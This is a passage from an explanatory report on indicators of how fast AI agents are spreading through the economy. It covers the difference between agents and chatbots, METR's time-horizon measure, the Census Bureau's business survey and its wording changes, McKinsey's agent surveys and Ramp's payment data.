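# Indicators of AI agent progress: enterprise adoption, job displacement and platform consolidation

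## What counts as a leading sign that AI agents are spreading

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by calling tools such as a web browser, a database or a program that runs code. Software companies sell agents for programming, customer service, bookkeeping and other office work. Governments, investors and workers want to know how fast agents are spreading through the economy and whether people are losing jobs to them. No single statistic answers either question, so forecasters use indirect signals, such as how many firms say in surveys that they use AI, what they pay for it, whom they hire and which suppliers they buy from. Some of these signals move earlier than others, and several measure something other than agents.

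### Agents, chatbots and fixed automation

An agent consists of a language model and the software around it. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, calls this software a scaffold in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The scaffold gives the model its tools and manages the loop in which the model acts, receives the result and acts again.

An ordinary office task shows how this differs from older software. A company ordered ten chairs, and the supplier's invoice bills it for twelve.

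With fixed automation, a programmer writes the procedure in advance. The software reads the order number on the invoice, finds the order and pays if the amounts match. Otherwise, it puts the invoice in a clerk's queue, as it would here because the invoice is for twelve and the order is for ten.

The clerk pastes the invoice and the order into a chatbot and asks what is wrong. The chatbot finds the two extra chairs and drafts an email to the supplier. The clerk still has to check the delivery, send the email and enter the payment.

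The clerk asks an agent to settle the invoice. The agent looks up the order, finds the mismatch, and checks the warehouse log, which shows that twelve chairs arrived. It then searches the office mail, finds a manager's message asking for two more, corrects the order and prepares the payment for the clerk to approve. Nobody specified these steps in advance, and a different discrepancy would have led to different ones.

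In scripted software the programmer chooses the next step, with a chatbot the clerk does, and with an agent the model does. It is hard to tell from outside a firm whether its staff are using a chatbot or an agent, because one subscription often covers both. Neither a payment record nor a "yes" to a survey question about AI shows which one the clerk used.

### From capability to employment

Several steps separate an agent that can settle an invoice from a fall in the number of accounts clerks, and each kind of signal belongs to one of those steps.

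| Stage | In the invoice office | Signals |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | An agent settles test invoices correctly | Test scores; scores of how exposed an occupation's tasks are to AI |
| Trial | The company lets an agent handle one supplier's invoices for a month | Surveys of firms; first payments to AI suppliers |
| Routine use | The agent handles most invoices every day | Repeat spending; counts of the text that models process; logs of tool calls; surveys of working hours |
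| Changed hiring | A clerk leaves and the company does not advertise the post | Job postings; hires at firms that use AI |
| Changed employment and output | The economy has fewer clerks, or the same clerks process more invoices | Payroll records; unemployment; layoff announcements; productivity |

A strong signal at one stage makes change at the next more likely but doesn't guarantee it. The company may end the trial because the agent made one expensive mistake, or because its auditors won't let software prepare payments. It may use the agent every day but keep all its clerks and have them chase unpaid bills instead. It may stop hiring clerks but still employ as many people as before, in other jobs.

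Hiring can also fall before agents are in routine use, reversing the usual order. A manager who expects agents to take over invoices next year may freeze hiring now. Anyone who assumes the usual order would then be wrong about why hiring fell.

Market structure is separate from the chain of stages. Measures such as the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which sums the squared market shares of suppliers, show how concentrated the supply of agents is, not how much work agents do. Panels of forecasters use signals from every stage.

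### Leading, coincident and lagging indicators

The terms "leading" and "lagging" come from the study of recessions. A committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research, a private American research organisation, dates the peaks and troughs of the US economy, and economists sort other data series by when they turn relative to those dates. *Lagging, Leading, And Coincident Indicators*, an encyclopedia entry, gives the standard definitions: leading indicators generally turn before the peaks and troughs, coincident indicators at about the same time, and lagging indicators after a recession or recovery has begun.

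The length of the factory workweek is a leading indicator because employers with too few orders cut overtime before they cut staff. A good leading indicator usually reflects a decision like this, one that people can make quickly and cheaply before they make a slower, more expensive one. For AI agents, the nearest equivalent is leaving a vacancy open, which costs a firm less than dismissing someone.

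No single data series is a reliable leading indicator, so The Conference Board, a business research association, combines ten into one index for the United States. The index turns about seven months before the economy does, according to *Conference Board Leading Economic Index May 2025* (2025). To guard against false alarms, The Conference Board requires the index to meet two criteria at once before it signals a recession.

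Even a well-tested leading index can differ from current conditions for some time. The American index fell in both October and November 2025, mainly because of weak consumer expectations and new orders, even though economic growth had just reached 4.4% in the third quarter. The Conference Board's *Conference Board Leading Economic Index November 2025* nonetheless treated the index as a sign of slower growth in 2026. The two figures are compatible because they refer to different periods. Similarly, the use of AI agents can rise rapidly while employment remains steady, so a rapid rise in use does not show that employment has already changed.

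An indicator is leading only relative to a particular event. Job postings lead payroll employment but lag the trials that may have prompted a firm to post fewer jobs. Publication delays also reduce how much warning an indicator gives. If a series turns seven months before the outcome and statisticians need five months to publish it, forecasters have two months of warning.

### Tests for a good indicator

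Five questions decide how much a signal of agent use is worth.

1. Does it measure agents or AI in general? A firm whose staff polish emails with a chatbot and a firm whose agents run its accounts may give the same answer to a survey. Counts of tool calls come closer to agents but exist only where a supplier records and publishes them.

2. Whom does it cover? A payment company has records of its own customers, and an AI developer has records of its own users. Neither group need resemble the whole economy. Goldschlag, in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, a set of proposals from the Economic Innovation Group in Washington, recommends that AI developers share usage data with statistical agencies, which could match the data to a nationally representative sample of businesses.

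3. How late does it arrive? Official surveys tend to have good coverage and slow schedules. Goldschlag wants AI questions in the Annual Business Survey every year, and more frequent AI supplements to the Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The US Census Bureau runs both.

4. Can interested parties inflate it? Suppliers want to report growth. Employers have a motive too: as a review of research for the think tank Brookings observes, a chief executive can more proudly blame AI for layoffs than admit to having hired too many people after the pandemic. Goldschlag's proposal to ask employers in the official survey of job openings about AI-related layoffs would improve coverage, but the answers would still rest on the firm's own assessment.

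5. Has it ever moved before the outcome? Business-cycle economists can compare a series with a long list of dated recessions. The spread of agents is a single episode, still under way, so nobody can yet compile such a record.

The last question is the hardest to answer. For now, the case that a signal leads employment rests mostly on its place in the chain and a plausible mechanism, which are weaker support than a track record. Forecasters should therefore be slow to treat any one series as decisive.

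Indicators can also mislead because researchers study what they have data on, a problem the Brookings review calls "streetlamp bias." Programming, for example, leaves detailed digital records, while a conversation in which a manager decides not to replace a clerk leaves almost none. Several well-documented data series may agree only because they all cover the same kind of worker.

### Breadth and depth

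Surveys of firms usually measure the breadth of AI use, which is the share of firms that use AI at all. Depth is how much of their work those firms do with it. The two can change separately, so breadth alone can be badly misleading.

An economy of ten firms, each with 100 workers on a 40-hour week, has 40,000 working hours a week. If four of the firms use AI, breadth is 40%. If those four do 5% of their 16,000 hours of work with AI, that comes to 800 hours, or 2% of all hours in the economy.

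A year later, the same four firms use AI and the other six still do not, so breadth is still 40%. But the four now do 15% of their work with AI. The amount of work done with AI has tripled to 2,400 hours, or 6% of the ten firms' total.

When all firms are the same size, the relation is a simple product:

share of all work done with AI = breadth × depth among users

Breadth times depth is 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.02 in the first year and 0.40 × 0.15 = 0.06 in the second. If breadth instead doubled to 80% while depth fell to 2.5%, the headline figure would look like a boom, but the hours would stay at 800.

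Because real firms differ in size, breadth can have two correct figures. Suppose the four users employed 700 of the 1,000 workers. Breadth would still be 40% by count of firms, but 70% if each firm counted in proportion to its workers (an employment-weighted rate). If one publication used the first rate and the next used the second, the rise would not be evidence that AI had spread.

Depth matters more for employment. The rise from 800 to 2,400 hours equals the working time of 40 full-time employees, but work done with AI does not necessarily replace human work, since a clerk who checks invoices alongside an agent still works the full hour. Depth is also harder to measure because few firms log which hours involved AI. Goldschlag notes that shared data from AI developers would let statisticians separate businesses by how intensively they use AI.

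### METR's time horizon, the signal furthest upstream

The best-known measure of what agents can do is METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that an agent completes successfully 50% of the time. It measures task difficulty, not how long the agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

To find it, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a large set of tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as each task's length. An agent then attempts every task six times. METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task, which one can write as

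P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time, h the time horizon and b a positive number that sets how steeply success falls off. When t equals h, the chance is one half. To find the length at which the agent succeeds 80% of the time, set P to 0.8, which gives t = h × (1/4)^(1/b). With b equal to 1, an agent with an eight-hour horizon would reach 80% reliability only on two-hour tasks. An office that cannot accept a coin-toss on each invoice should look at the shorter figure.

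*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months, with the best models then at about an hour. In May 2026 METR added a notice to its published results that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added tasks that would take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, states that some capabilities were still growing exponentially and gives four months as the doubling time on METR's chart before the update.

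The growth rate of AI time horizons is better established than their length. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis, the pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long tasks take humans and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks barely get harder for AI as the time they take humans rises from two minutes to 30. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases, so equal steps on METR's chart do not always represent equal progress.

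### Why capability does not show diffusion

Diffusion is the spread of a technology across firms, tasks and hours of work. METR warns against using its time horizon to infer diffusion or job loss. The tasks used to measure it come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity. They suit a newcomer with no background knowledge, whereas an experienced employee draws on years of context. A computer can check whether the tasks were completed successfully, but most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score.

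Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that AI capabilities have recently accelerated mostly in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train models on the results. *Have AI capabilities accelerated* cautions that progress in other work may not have sped up as much. METR's November tests included tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America, one task asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Still, the newest models are "borderline above the bar" on that task, while those from a year earlier were clearly below it.

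Tests on actual office work point the same way. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met Epoch's standard for its employees, not even the two models that lead its capabilities index. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from that index with figures OpenAI and Google have released on their internal AI use. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios depend heavily on the extrapolation, and Naam acknowledges the objection that the index may not be the ideal measure. The ratios are therefore better evidence of a large gap than of its exact size.

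Even if the gap closed tomorrow, firms would still have to buy agents, connect them to their records, decide who is responsible for mistakes and reorganize the work of the people around them. The Brookings review notes that earlier technologies showed up in economic data years or decades after they arrived, once businesses had adapted their processes. It predicts that any lasting effect of today's language models on employment or output will also take years to appear. It also finds a gap between potential and use today, with several kinds of clerical and administrative work ranking high on exposure to AI but low on how much workers currently use it.

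## Surveys of firms and workers

The US Census Bureau asks firms about their AI use, sales, staffing and prices every two weeks in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS). In the two weeks to November 1, 2026, 25.0% of employers said they had used AI.

Other surveys produce very different figures. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff note, compares three from the end of 2025: about 18% from the Census, 41% from a survey of workers and 78% from a survey of executives. A journalist could report any of them as "the AI adoption rate", and none of them is specific to agents.

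### How the Census Bureau runs its survey

Each year the Bureau draws a sample of about 1.2 million employers and divides it into six panels of about 200,000 businesses. It contacts a different panel every two weeks, so it surveys each business once every 12 weeks. The sample excludes farms, railroads, government bodies, religious organisations, private households and self-employed people with no staff, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026).

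The survey is voluntary, and about one business in ten responds. To compensate, the Bureau groups businesses by state, sector and size, and gives more weight to answers from the groups that respond least. It uses only three size classes, and the top one starts at 20 employees, so businesses with 30 and 30,000 employees fall into the same class. Weighting also can't correct for differences the Bureau doesn't observe. If owners who are keen on AI are also more willing to fill in an online form, the published rate of AI use is too high, and the margins of error don't reflect this because they cover only random sampling error. Such a bias probably stays much the same from month to month, so the survey is better evidence of how fast AI use is changing than of its exact level.

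Its results also appear quickly. The October 22, 2026 release covered the two weeks to October 4, 18 days earlier. By contrast, the Bureau did not publish a June 2025 household survey until April 2026. In that survey, 20.9% of adults said someone at home used AI as an assistant for work, as USAFacts reported in *How many Americans are using AI* (2026).

### A question that has changed twice

Until the autumn of 2025, the Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services." Allen notes that the Bureau chose this narrow phrase to capture significant use. A furniture maker whose office manager drafted advertisements with a chatbot could truthfully answer no. With this wording, the share of businesses reporting AI use rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% two years later.

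On November 17, 2025, the Bureau began asking whether a business used AI "in any of its business functions," so the furniture maker should now answer yes. The Economic Innovation Group noted that the first survey with the new question gave 17.3%. The rate had nearly doubled without any firm having to change what it did. A federal shutdown had cancelled the three surveys just before the switch, and the Bureau never ran the two questions side by side.

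No single conversion factor can join the old series to the new one, because the size of the change differed by industry. Allen found that the rate rose by 10.6 percentage points, or 47%, in professional services and by 7.5 points, or 159%, in manufacturing, which implies that the manufacturing rate went from just under 5% to about 12%. This is probably because many factories use AI in the office but few use it on the production line.

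The second change came on October 19, 2026. To comply with an executive order, the Bureau now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI" and explains in brackets that the older name was AI. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, traced both changes and wondered whether the new term would confuse people. In a possible sign of confusion, "do not know" answers reached 13.9%, compared with 10–11% at the end of 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026). IBTimes UK adds that nobody has established a link to the new name. The Bureau includes "do not know" answers in the total from which it calculates its percentages, so a confused owner who would once have said yes lowers the measured rate.

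So far the new wording seems to have had little effect on the headline rate. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which the consultancy Kent Applied compiled from Census data, puts the rate at 24.6% in the last survey before the change and at 24.2% and 25.0% in the next two. The rate had moved more than that between surveys with the same wording, falling from 18.9% to 17.5% in early 2026 before recovering.

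The 24 surveys between the two changes are the cleanest run of data, and in them the rate rose from 17.3% to 24.6%. About two thirds of the rise came after mid-April 2026, so by the best official measure, AI use among American firms was spreading faster in the middle of 2026 than in the previous winter.

A few months of this data can wrongly suggest a turning point. In September 2025, the asset manager Apollo Global Management published a chart in which AI use among large companies appeared to be declining, from about 14% in July to 12%. When Willison redrew the chart a year later, the rate for the same size class, measured with the newer wording, had risen from about 30% in February 2026 to about 40% in October.

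### Differences between sectors and sizes of firm

The differences in AI use between sectors are larger than the change over the past year. In spring 2026, AI use was 39.7% in the information sector, which includes software and publishing, 33.9% in finance and insurance, and about 14% in retail, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). At the end of 2025, it was about 33% in professional services and 8% in hotels and restaurants.

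AI use is also more common among large firms. In the six surveys up to October 4, 2026, an average of 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees reported using AI, compared with 21.1% of firms with five to nine employees and 23.3% of firms with one to four. Willison averages six surveys to cover all six panels and to reduce noise in the figures for large firms, which by Allen's count supply only about 2% of the roughly 20,000 responses in each survey, or about 440 firms.

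During the winter and early spring, use grew among firms with at least 20 employees but barely changed among smaller ones. Use among small firms seems to have grown since then. The Bureau put use in the smallest size class below 20% in the spring, and Willison's average for the autumn is more than three percentage points higher.

### Counting firms and counting workers

Firm size matters because a few large firms employ most of the workforce. The first three columns below come from Allen, and the last comes from Willison's averages. The rate for firms with fewer than 50 employees is the simple average of four smaller size classes.

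| Employees | Share of US firms | Share of jobs | Firms using AI, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 95% | 26.6% | 22.6% |
| 50–99 | 2.6% | 7.6% | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 1.5% | 9.7% | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56.2% | 40.7% |

To get the rate by count of firms, multiply each class's rate by its share of firms and add up:

0.95 × 22.6 + 0.026 × 27.9 + 0.015 × 33.5 + 0.009 × 40.7 ≈ 23%

For the employment-weighted rate, use the shares of jobs instead:

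0.266 × 22.6 + 0.076 × 27.9 + 0.097 × 33.5 + 0.562 × 40.7 ≈ 34%

The same answers from the same firms give 23% or 34%, depending on how the firms are weighted. The 34% is the share of employees who work at a firm that uses AI, not the share who use AI themselves. All 50,000 employees of a bank would be counted even if only one department were trying it out.

A forecaster who watches only the Census headline rate, which counts every firm equally, could also miss the arrival of AI at most of the country's largest employers. If every firm with at least 250 employees that does not yet use AI started tomorrow, the employment-weighted rate would double to about 68%. The rate by count of firms would rise by half a percentage point, which is less than it often moves between one survey and the next.

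The Bureau bases its headline rate on the number of firms, but it has also released an employment-weighted rate from a longer questionnaire that it sent out over the winter of 2025–26. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), a Census working paper, covers about 117,000 responses and puts AI use at 18% of firms, or 32% when weighted by employment. This 14-point gap is wider than the one in the example because AI use keeps rising with firm size beyond 250 employees. The rate was already 50–60% among very large firms in information, finance and professional services.

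### What firms use AI for

The longer questionnaire, known as the AI supplement, is the best official evidence on depth of use. Most use was shallow, with 57% of the firms that used AI applying it in three or fewer of the 15 business functions on the Bureau's list. The most common function was sales and marketing, at 52% of users, followed by strategy and business development at 45% and information technology at 41%. Production, distribution and purchasing were among the least common.

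The Bureau also asked what employees did with generative AI, the kind that writes text or code on request. In 85% of the firms where employees used it, they wrote or edited documents and emails, and in half they searched for information. Only 13% of firms reported coding, as Tabarrok (2026) noted when summarizing the results in *AI and Employment*. Much of the evidence on agents comes from programming, so it may not reflect how most firms use AI.

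Tabarrok reports that 64% of firms using AI had changed nothing about their business in order to use it. About 15% had trained existing staff, another 15% had developed new workflows, and just over 1% had hired anyone with AI skills.

The questionnaire for the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2025) has no question about AI agents. Its closest term is "virtual agents," which it lists as an example of AI, so the answers cannot distinguish agents from chatbots.

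Two of the answers nevertheless give a rough idea of how many firms could have been using agents seriously at the time. Using an agent to settle invoices normally means changing how the office works and handing over work that a person used to do. Among firms using AI, 15% had developed new workflows, and 10% said AI had performed a task previously done by an employee. Since about 18% of all firms used AI, these shares equal roughly 3% and 2% of American employers. Neither figure is a strict upper limit, because a firm can switch on an agent inside software it already owns without considering it a new workflow, and the survey is almost a year old.

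Among firms where AI had taken over tasks, the share saying it had taken over a large number rose from 2.4% in the first supplement to 7.1% in the second, two years later. The share reporting a moderate number rose from 13% to 22%. If agents are replacing human work, the change should appear first in this small group, so its figure in the next supplement will be more informative than the headline rate.

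### What firms say about headcount

The supplement asked firms whether AI had changed their total employment over the previous six months. In the latest results, 2.3% said AI had increased it, 2.0% said AI had decreased it and 95.7% reported no change. The answers in early 2024 were almost the same, at 2.8%, 2.6% and 94.6%. Tabarrok says that weighting by employment makes little difference, and takes the results as unusually direct evidence that AI has not yet affected employment at most firms that use it.

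Firms that reported no AI use were not asked this question, so the 2.0% is a share of firms that use AI or might be using it. As a share of all employers, it is well under 1%.

Tabarrok's reading is fair, but the question would miss several kinds of displacement. It records the direction of change and not the size, so a company that cut 5,000 jobs counts the same as one that cut a single job. It also covers only total employment, so the company in the invoice example that left one clerk's post vacant might well answer "did not change," as might one that replaced five clerks with five engineers. Finally, it relies on someone at the firm knowing what employment would have been without AI.

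One result in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* does link AI to lower employment. Firms that had put AI into more business functions, and had invested more in adapting to it, were more likely to report a decrease in employment. After controlling for those two factors, the analysis found no significant link between workers' use of AI in their own tasks and employment decreases. This is what one would expect if displacement comes from reorganising the business around AI rather than from staff using chatbots. But the result is a correlation, and firms that were already shrinking may have turned to AI to cope with fewer people.

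### Firms' plans as a forecast

The Bureau also asks firms whether they expect to use AI in the next six months. If the answers predict later use, they are a leading indicator with a known lead time. *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, a July 2026 working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, tests this by comparing expected use with the rate firms reported six months later.

Firms' record of predicting their own AI use is mixed but improving. In the third quarter of 2023, firms' expectations implied that the share using AI would grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%, according to TechInformed's account of the paper. Firms then underestimated growth for a period. Their expectations were close by the end of 2025, when a little over 20% expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21% reported using it in the second quarter of 2026. According to the paper,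 firms may be learning to judge where AI is useful to them, but a longer series is needed before calling this a trend.

A fair test of firms' plans is whether they predict AI use better than a forecast of no change. In 2023 they were only slightly better, because a forecast of no change would have been 14% too low and the plans were at least 11% too high. In late 2025, when about 17.5% of firms were using AI, the plans were clearly better. They were only about one point too low, while a forecast of no change would have been nearly four points too low.

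That close match is not very impressive, because a firm that already uses AI and means to continue also answers yes to the question about future use. Most of the 20% were therefore probably existing users. The only new information in the plans was the gap between expected and current use, about three points.

The match also holds only at the national level. Firms in finance and professional services, where AI use is high, still underestimated their own growth in late 2025. Nobody can properly check the plans that firms stated in the months before November 2025, because the question they answered about the future differed from the one they answered when that time came.

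Firms' stated motives have been a poorer guide. The same working paper compared firms' reasons for adopting AI in 2016–2018 with what later happened in their industries. Where firms had wanted to automate labour, labour's contribution to output growth showed no statistically significant relative decline. AI systems at the time were older and narrower, so the finding may not apply to agents. It is still a reason for caution when a company says it is adopting AI to need fewer people.

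### What workers report

Workers can report AI use that their employers may not know about. The Real-Time Population Survey, which academic economists run every quarter, asks 5,000 to 6,000 Americans whether they use generative AI for their jobs. In November 2025, 40.7% of the workforce did, up 9.7 percentage points in a year, according to Allen's summary. But only 12% of the workforce, less than a third of those users, had used it every day in the previous week. Gallup, the polling company, had found 8% daily use in mid-2025. Daily use is a better guide than overall use to whether people's work depends on AI.

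The workers' answers are hard to reconcile with those of the firms. In the Census supplement, 23% of firms said their employees used AI for work tasks, or 41% when weighted by employment. The weighted figure counts everyone at a firm where anybody uses AI, so it ought to be well above the share of workers who use it themselves, but that share is also 41%. The worker survey includes groups that the Census survey leaves out, such as public employees, but this difference seems too small to explain the match. Either workers overstate their use or whoever fills in the Census form does not know about much of it. Early surveys of workplace AI support the second explanation, since they found many employees using it without their managers' knowledge.

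Reported AI use may also be growing less steadily in the worker surveys than in the Census series. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), which collects these surveys, reports that most show rising use, but some recent results show a reversal in workplace use.

Hours of use would be more informative than either headline figure, and forecasters have begun to predict the share of working time that involves AI. The available survey figures are low. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) found that senior executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, which is less than 4% of a 40-hour week. If 41% of American workers used it for that long, AI would be involved in about 1.5% of all working hours. This estimate is only an illustration, because executives are not typical workers.

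None of these surveys would detect an agent working on its own. If an agent now handles a clerk's invoices, the clerk spends no hours using AI and may truthfully report that. Surveys of workers could even show AI use falling as agents take over whole jobs that people used to do with a chatbot.

### Executives in four countries

Yotzov and colleagues, including researchers from the Bank of England, the Bundesbank and the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. They found that 69% of firms used AI. Nine in ten executives reported that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. Executives predicted that AI would reduce employment by 0.7% and raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, while employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%.

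The Census Bureau's question about plans covers AI use, not staffing, so the Bureau of Economic Analysis test doesn't show whether executives can predict their own headcount. But firms overestimated AI use in 2023 and later underestimated it, which gives little reason to trust a forecast as precise as 0.7%.

The 78% in Allen's comparison is an employment-weighted figure from the American executives in this group, whom the Atlanta Fed surveyed in November 2025. Allen suspects that differences in the samples and in what the surveys measure explain most of the gap between it and the Census Bureau's 18%. The supplement, which the Census Bureau released three weeks after Allen's note, casts doubt on this because the Census figure is still only 32% when weighted by employment.

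The Atlanta Fed's question probably explains much of the difference, because it gave executives a list of seven technologies that included robotics, autonomous vehicles and data processing with machine learning. For text generation with language models, which is closest to what people now mean by AI, the figure was 54%. Executives may also know more than whoever fills in the Census form, or feel that they should be seen using AI. The executive survey had 1,032 responses, compared with 117,000 for the Census survey, and there is no way to tell how much enthusiasm for AI affected who took part, so the executives' figure is best treated as an upper limit.

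The British government asks more about depth of AI use than the Census Bureau does. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) covers the percentage of staff who use AI, how often they use it, what firms spend on it and how they expect their workforce to change by 2030. An American survey with the same questions would let forecasters estimate depth of use directly.

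### Surveys that ask about agents

Forecasters have to rely on industry surveys for data on agents. The most widely quoted is the annual survey by the consulting firm McKinsey. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40% of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue say their organisation is scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations, the figure stayed at 22%.

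The survey ran from May 4 to June 8, 2026, and had 1,719 respondents in 97 countries. McKinsey weights the answers by each country's share of world output. Thirty-six percent of respondents work for organisations above the $1 billion line, so the 40% is based on about 620 people. The survey was conducted online and was not a random sample of the world's companies. If it had been, the margin of error for a group that size would be about four points either way, and a 13-point rise would be too large to attribute to chance, provided the previous year's group was of similar size. But people whose firms are doing a lot with AI have more reason to answer questions about it, and if more of them took part this year, the rate would rise without any change in use.

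An organisation is "scaling" agents if it has taken them beyond a trial in at least part of its business, however small. According to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, only 12% of respondents report scaling agents in IT, the leading function, followed by 11% in knowledge management and 10% in software engineering. Manufacturing is last at 3%. ITPro quotes McKinsey as saying that about two in ten have reached the scaling phase "across their organization," compared with 47% for chatbots. The two size groups together imply an overall rate closer to 28%. The country weights may explain some of the difference, and a stricter reading of "across" the rest. The same survey can therefore support a figure of 40%, 20% or 12% for agent use, depending on which organisations are counted and how widely they must use agents.

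The 22% figure for smaller organisations is the least believable as a description of ordinary businesses. Nearly every American firm has less than $1 billion in revenue, and in the autumn of 2026 only about 23% of American firms with fewer than 50 employees used AI of any kind. If 22% of ordinary small businesses were scaling agents, almost every one that used AI would have to be doing so, but in the Census supplement most AI users had changed nothing about their business. McKinsey's smaller organisations are probably mostly mid-sized companies with enough staff to have someone responsible for AI. The lack of growth among them is more interesting because, even in a sample likely to lean towards enthusiasts, agents spread only among the largest firms this year.

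McKinsey also has an interest in the results because it sells advice on adopting AI, and a report that large companies are moving ahead gives others a reason to hire consultants. This interest is more likely to affect which questions McKinsey asks and which results it puts first than to lead it to inflate the numbers, since a flat 22% does little to help it sell that advice.

### Old products under a new name

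Loose use of the word "agent" can also distort survey results. Buyers now want agents, so suppliers have good reason to apply the word to chatbots and fixed automation. If a supplier renames a product that its customers already have, those customers can report the following year that they have adopted agents, which raises the adoption rate even though nobody's work has changed. This may explain some of the increase from 27% to 40%, but the published results do not allow us to tell how much.

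The term "agent" was used loosely well before the current wave of AI agents. The Census Bureau has listed "virtual agents" as an example of AI since 2023, when the phrase usually meant a chatbot on a company's help page. Its newest wording mentions "virtual SI agents for customer service," which could mean either such a chatbot or a system that looks up an order and issues a refund.

Surveys can also make the opposite error and miss real use. Goldschlag points out that workers may use AI inside specialised software without knowing it. A bookkeeper whose accounting software has added an agent, for example, may say she doesn't use AI. The two errors won't fully cancel out, because relabelling probably has more effect on surveys of managers who buy software, and hidden AI on surveys of the people who use it.

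A better survey would describe what the software does without using the word "agent". It could ask whether the system decides its own next step, whether it can change records or send messages, and whether a person approves each action. The Census supplement already has one question of this kind, about whether AI has taken over operations that existing software or equipment used to perform. A firm using an old product under a new name would have to answer no to such a question.

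### Choosing a figure

No survey yet measures how many ordinary firms have agents doing regular work. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, advises stating the population, period and definition next to every percentage, a standard that many of the figures in circulation don't meet. The sources for a figure on mainstream deployment rank roughly as follows.

1. The Census Bureau's biweekly rate comes first. Every firm that uses agents uses AI, so the 25.0% of November 2026 is a rough ceiling for agents, with some allowance for use that respondents do not know about. Compare only surveys with the same wording, and average six of them for any single sector or size of firm. Check the dates too, because the Bureau labels its 19.8% from last spring May 3, when collection ended, while Kent Applied labels the same result April 19, the end of the two weeks that firms were reporting on.

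2. For the share of the workforce at firms that use AI, take the employment-weighted 32% from the Census supplement. It dates from the winter of 2025–26 and is certainly too low by now.

3. For what workers do themselves, the Real-Time Population Survey is the best source. Its 12% for daily use is closer to mainstream deployment than its 41% for any use.

4. McKinsey's 40% is usable for agents at large companies, as long as the sentence says that it is a share of survey respondents and that "scaling" may involve a single department. The 22% for smaller organisations should not stand in for small businesses.

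5. Surveys of executives give an upper limit on how many people work somewhere that has AI. Payment records, in which more than half of the customers of the card company Ramp buy AI products, describe a particular group of firms and belong at about the same level.

6. A supplier's survey that does not state who answered, or what it counted as an agent, is not worth quoting at all.

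## Payment records and token counts

In October 2026, 56.8% of American businesses using Ramp, which supplies corporate cards and bill-paying software, paid for at least one AI product. In the Census Bureau's survey for the last two weeks of that month, 25.0% of employers reported using AI. Payment records avoid some weaknesses of surveys because nobody has to interpret a question or guess what colleagues are doing.

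Neither figure measures how much firms use AI, so forecasters look at spending and at counts of tokens, the units of text that models process. OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models, also records which responses end with a call to an outside tool. The resulting data is one of the few public series that come close to counting agents at work.

### How Ramp builds its index

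Ramp's customers pay suppliers by card, bank transfer or invoice and upload their receipts. Ramp's software extracts the merchant's name and the separate lines on each receipt, which helps it distinguish a Google advertising bill from a payment for Google's AI models. A firm counts as an adopter in any month in which it pays for an AI product, even a single $20 chatbot subscription, so the index measures how widely firms have adopted AI but not how heavily they use it. Ramp (2026) reports a sample of more than 85,000 businesses, up from about 50,000 in earlier versions.

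The share of Ramp's business customers using AI was 43.8% in September 2025 and 55.9% a year later. It rose by one percentage point in October, according to *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* by Ramp's lead economist, Kharazian (2026). In *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*, Ramp explained that it was putting more weight on spending per employee because the share of businesses using AI "is rapidly approaching 100%." At October's pace, Ramp's own customers would need more than three and a half years to reach 100%.

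Growth in spending has slowed much more than growth in adoption. According to Ramp's *The tokenmaxxing comedown*, the average customer's monthly spending on tokens rose 13-fold between January 2025 and January 2026, or about 24% a month. In October 2026, total AI spending reached a new peak but rose only 1.65%.

### Why the Census rate is less than half as high

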